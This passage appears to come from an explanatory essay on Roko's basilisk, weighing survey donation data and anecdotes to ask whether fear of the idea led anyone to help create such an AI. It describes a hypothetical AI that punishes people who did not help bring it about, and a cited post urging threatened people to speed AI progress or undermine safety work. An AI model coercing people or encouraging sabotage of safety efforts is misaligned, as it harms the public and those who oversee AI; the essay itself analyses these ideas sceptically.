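LaSota's blog is evidence that the idea, or something like it, can seriously trouble a person. It would be wrong to treat the basilisk as the cause of the killings, though, since the blog is not evidence about why anyone was killed.

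The demand LaSota feared was also the opposite of Roko's. Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to save the world, while LaSota's coalition would punish her for trying to save it, so nobody could satisfy both demands. In the sentence from her blog, LaSota describes what she believed but not whether the belief changed what she did.

### Whether fear has produced any help

A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that nobody changes how much they invest in creating beneficial AI because of the basilisk, since people are lazy and human psychology can't process acausal blackmail. But the commenter had met two unconnected people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Neither had got this hope from the basilisk. The commenter considered their hope basically the same idea in more human language, but it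 lacks the threat. The two people may also have started their projects for other reasons and thought of the reward afterwards.

Roko may have moved in the same direction. A member of a LessWrong chat channel told the survey's analyst that Roko had said in 2015 people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as to avoid punishment. This second-hand account contrasts sharply with his regret in 2010.

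The survey is the only source with figures on donations. People who thought Roko's argument was correct and people who had ever worried about the basilisk were each about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is the later name of the organisation that Roko's donors supported. At first sight, this matches Roko's prediction.

The analyst suspected a different explanation, that people capable of worrying about the basilisk already worry about AI in general and donate for that reason. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20% of people who are seriously concerned about AI donate, compared with 2% of everyone else, whether or not they believe in the basilisk. If 30% of believers are seriously concerned about AI, but only 10% of non-believers are, then 7.4% of believers will donate, compared with 3.8% of non-believers. Believers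 are almost twice as likely to donate, even though their belief in the basilisk has no effect on their giving.

The amounts also suggest that fear had little effect. The 75 believers reported giving $6,601 in total, or about $88 each. This was about 5% of all reported donations, roughly in line with their 5% share of the respondents. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, and those who worried only because they worried about everything gave less on average than everybody else. Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income, so a frightened person who sent $10 would have had little reason to feel safe. One false report of a large donation could have changed these figures completely, but they show no sign that anyone gave away their savings.

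It is also doubtful whether a donation to MIRI would count as help. It would have counted for Roko's benevolent AI, but the AI in the April 2026 version has no benevolent goals, and MIRI's attempts to make AI safe might prevent that AI from ever existing.

The post presenting that version comes closest to describing a change in behaviour. It argues that a rational person already caught by the threat would try to speed up AI progress. Failing that, they might resign from a job in AI safety or undermine efforts to warn the public. In the earlier thread, its author wrote that "even if I could contribute to alignment, I wouldn't because of the basilisk". (Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend.) If this is sincere, fear made the author willing to withhold work that they apparently weren't in a position to do anyway. The author had also looked for something a basilisk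 might want that wouldn't increase the risk of human extinction, which recalls Roko's attempt to pay with a lottery ticket.

Distress about the basilisk is real but uncommon, and it has led to almost no known help in creating such an AI. Some people may have helped without telling anyone, and fear may have made a few donations larger. But the people most troubled by the idea have mostly spent their time asking strangers whether they are safe.
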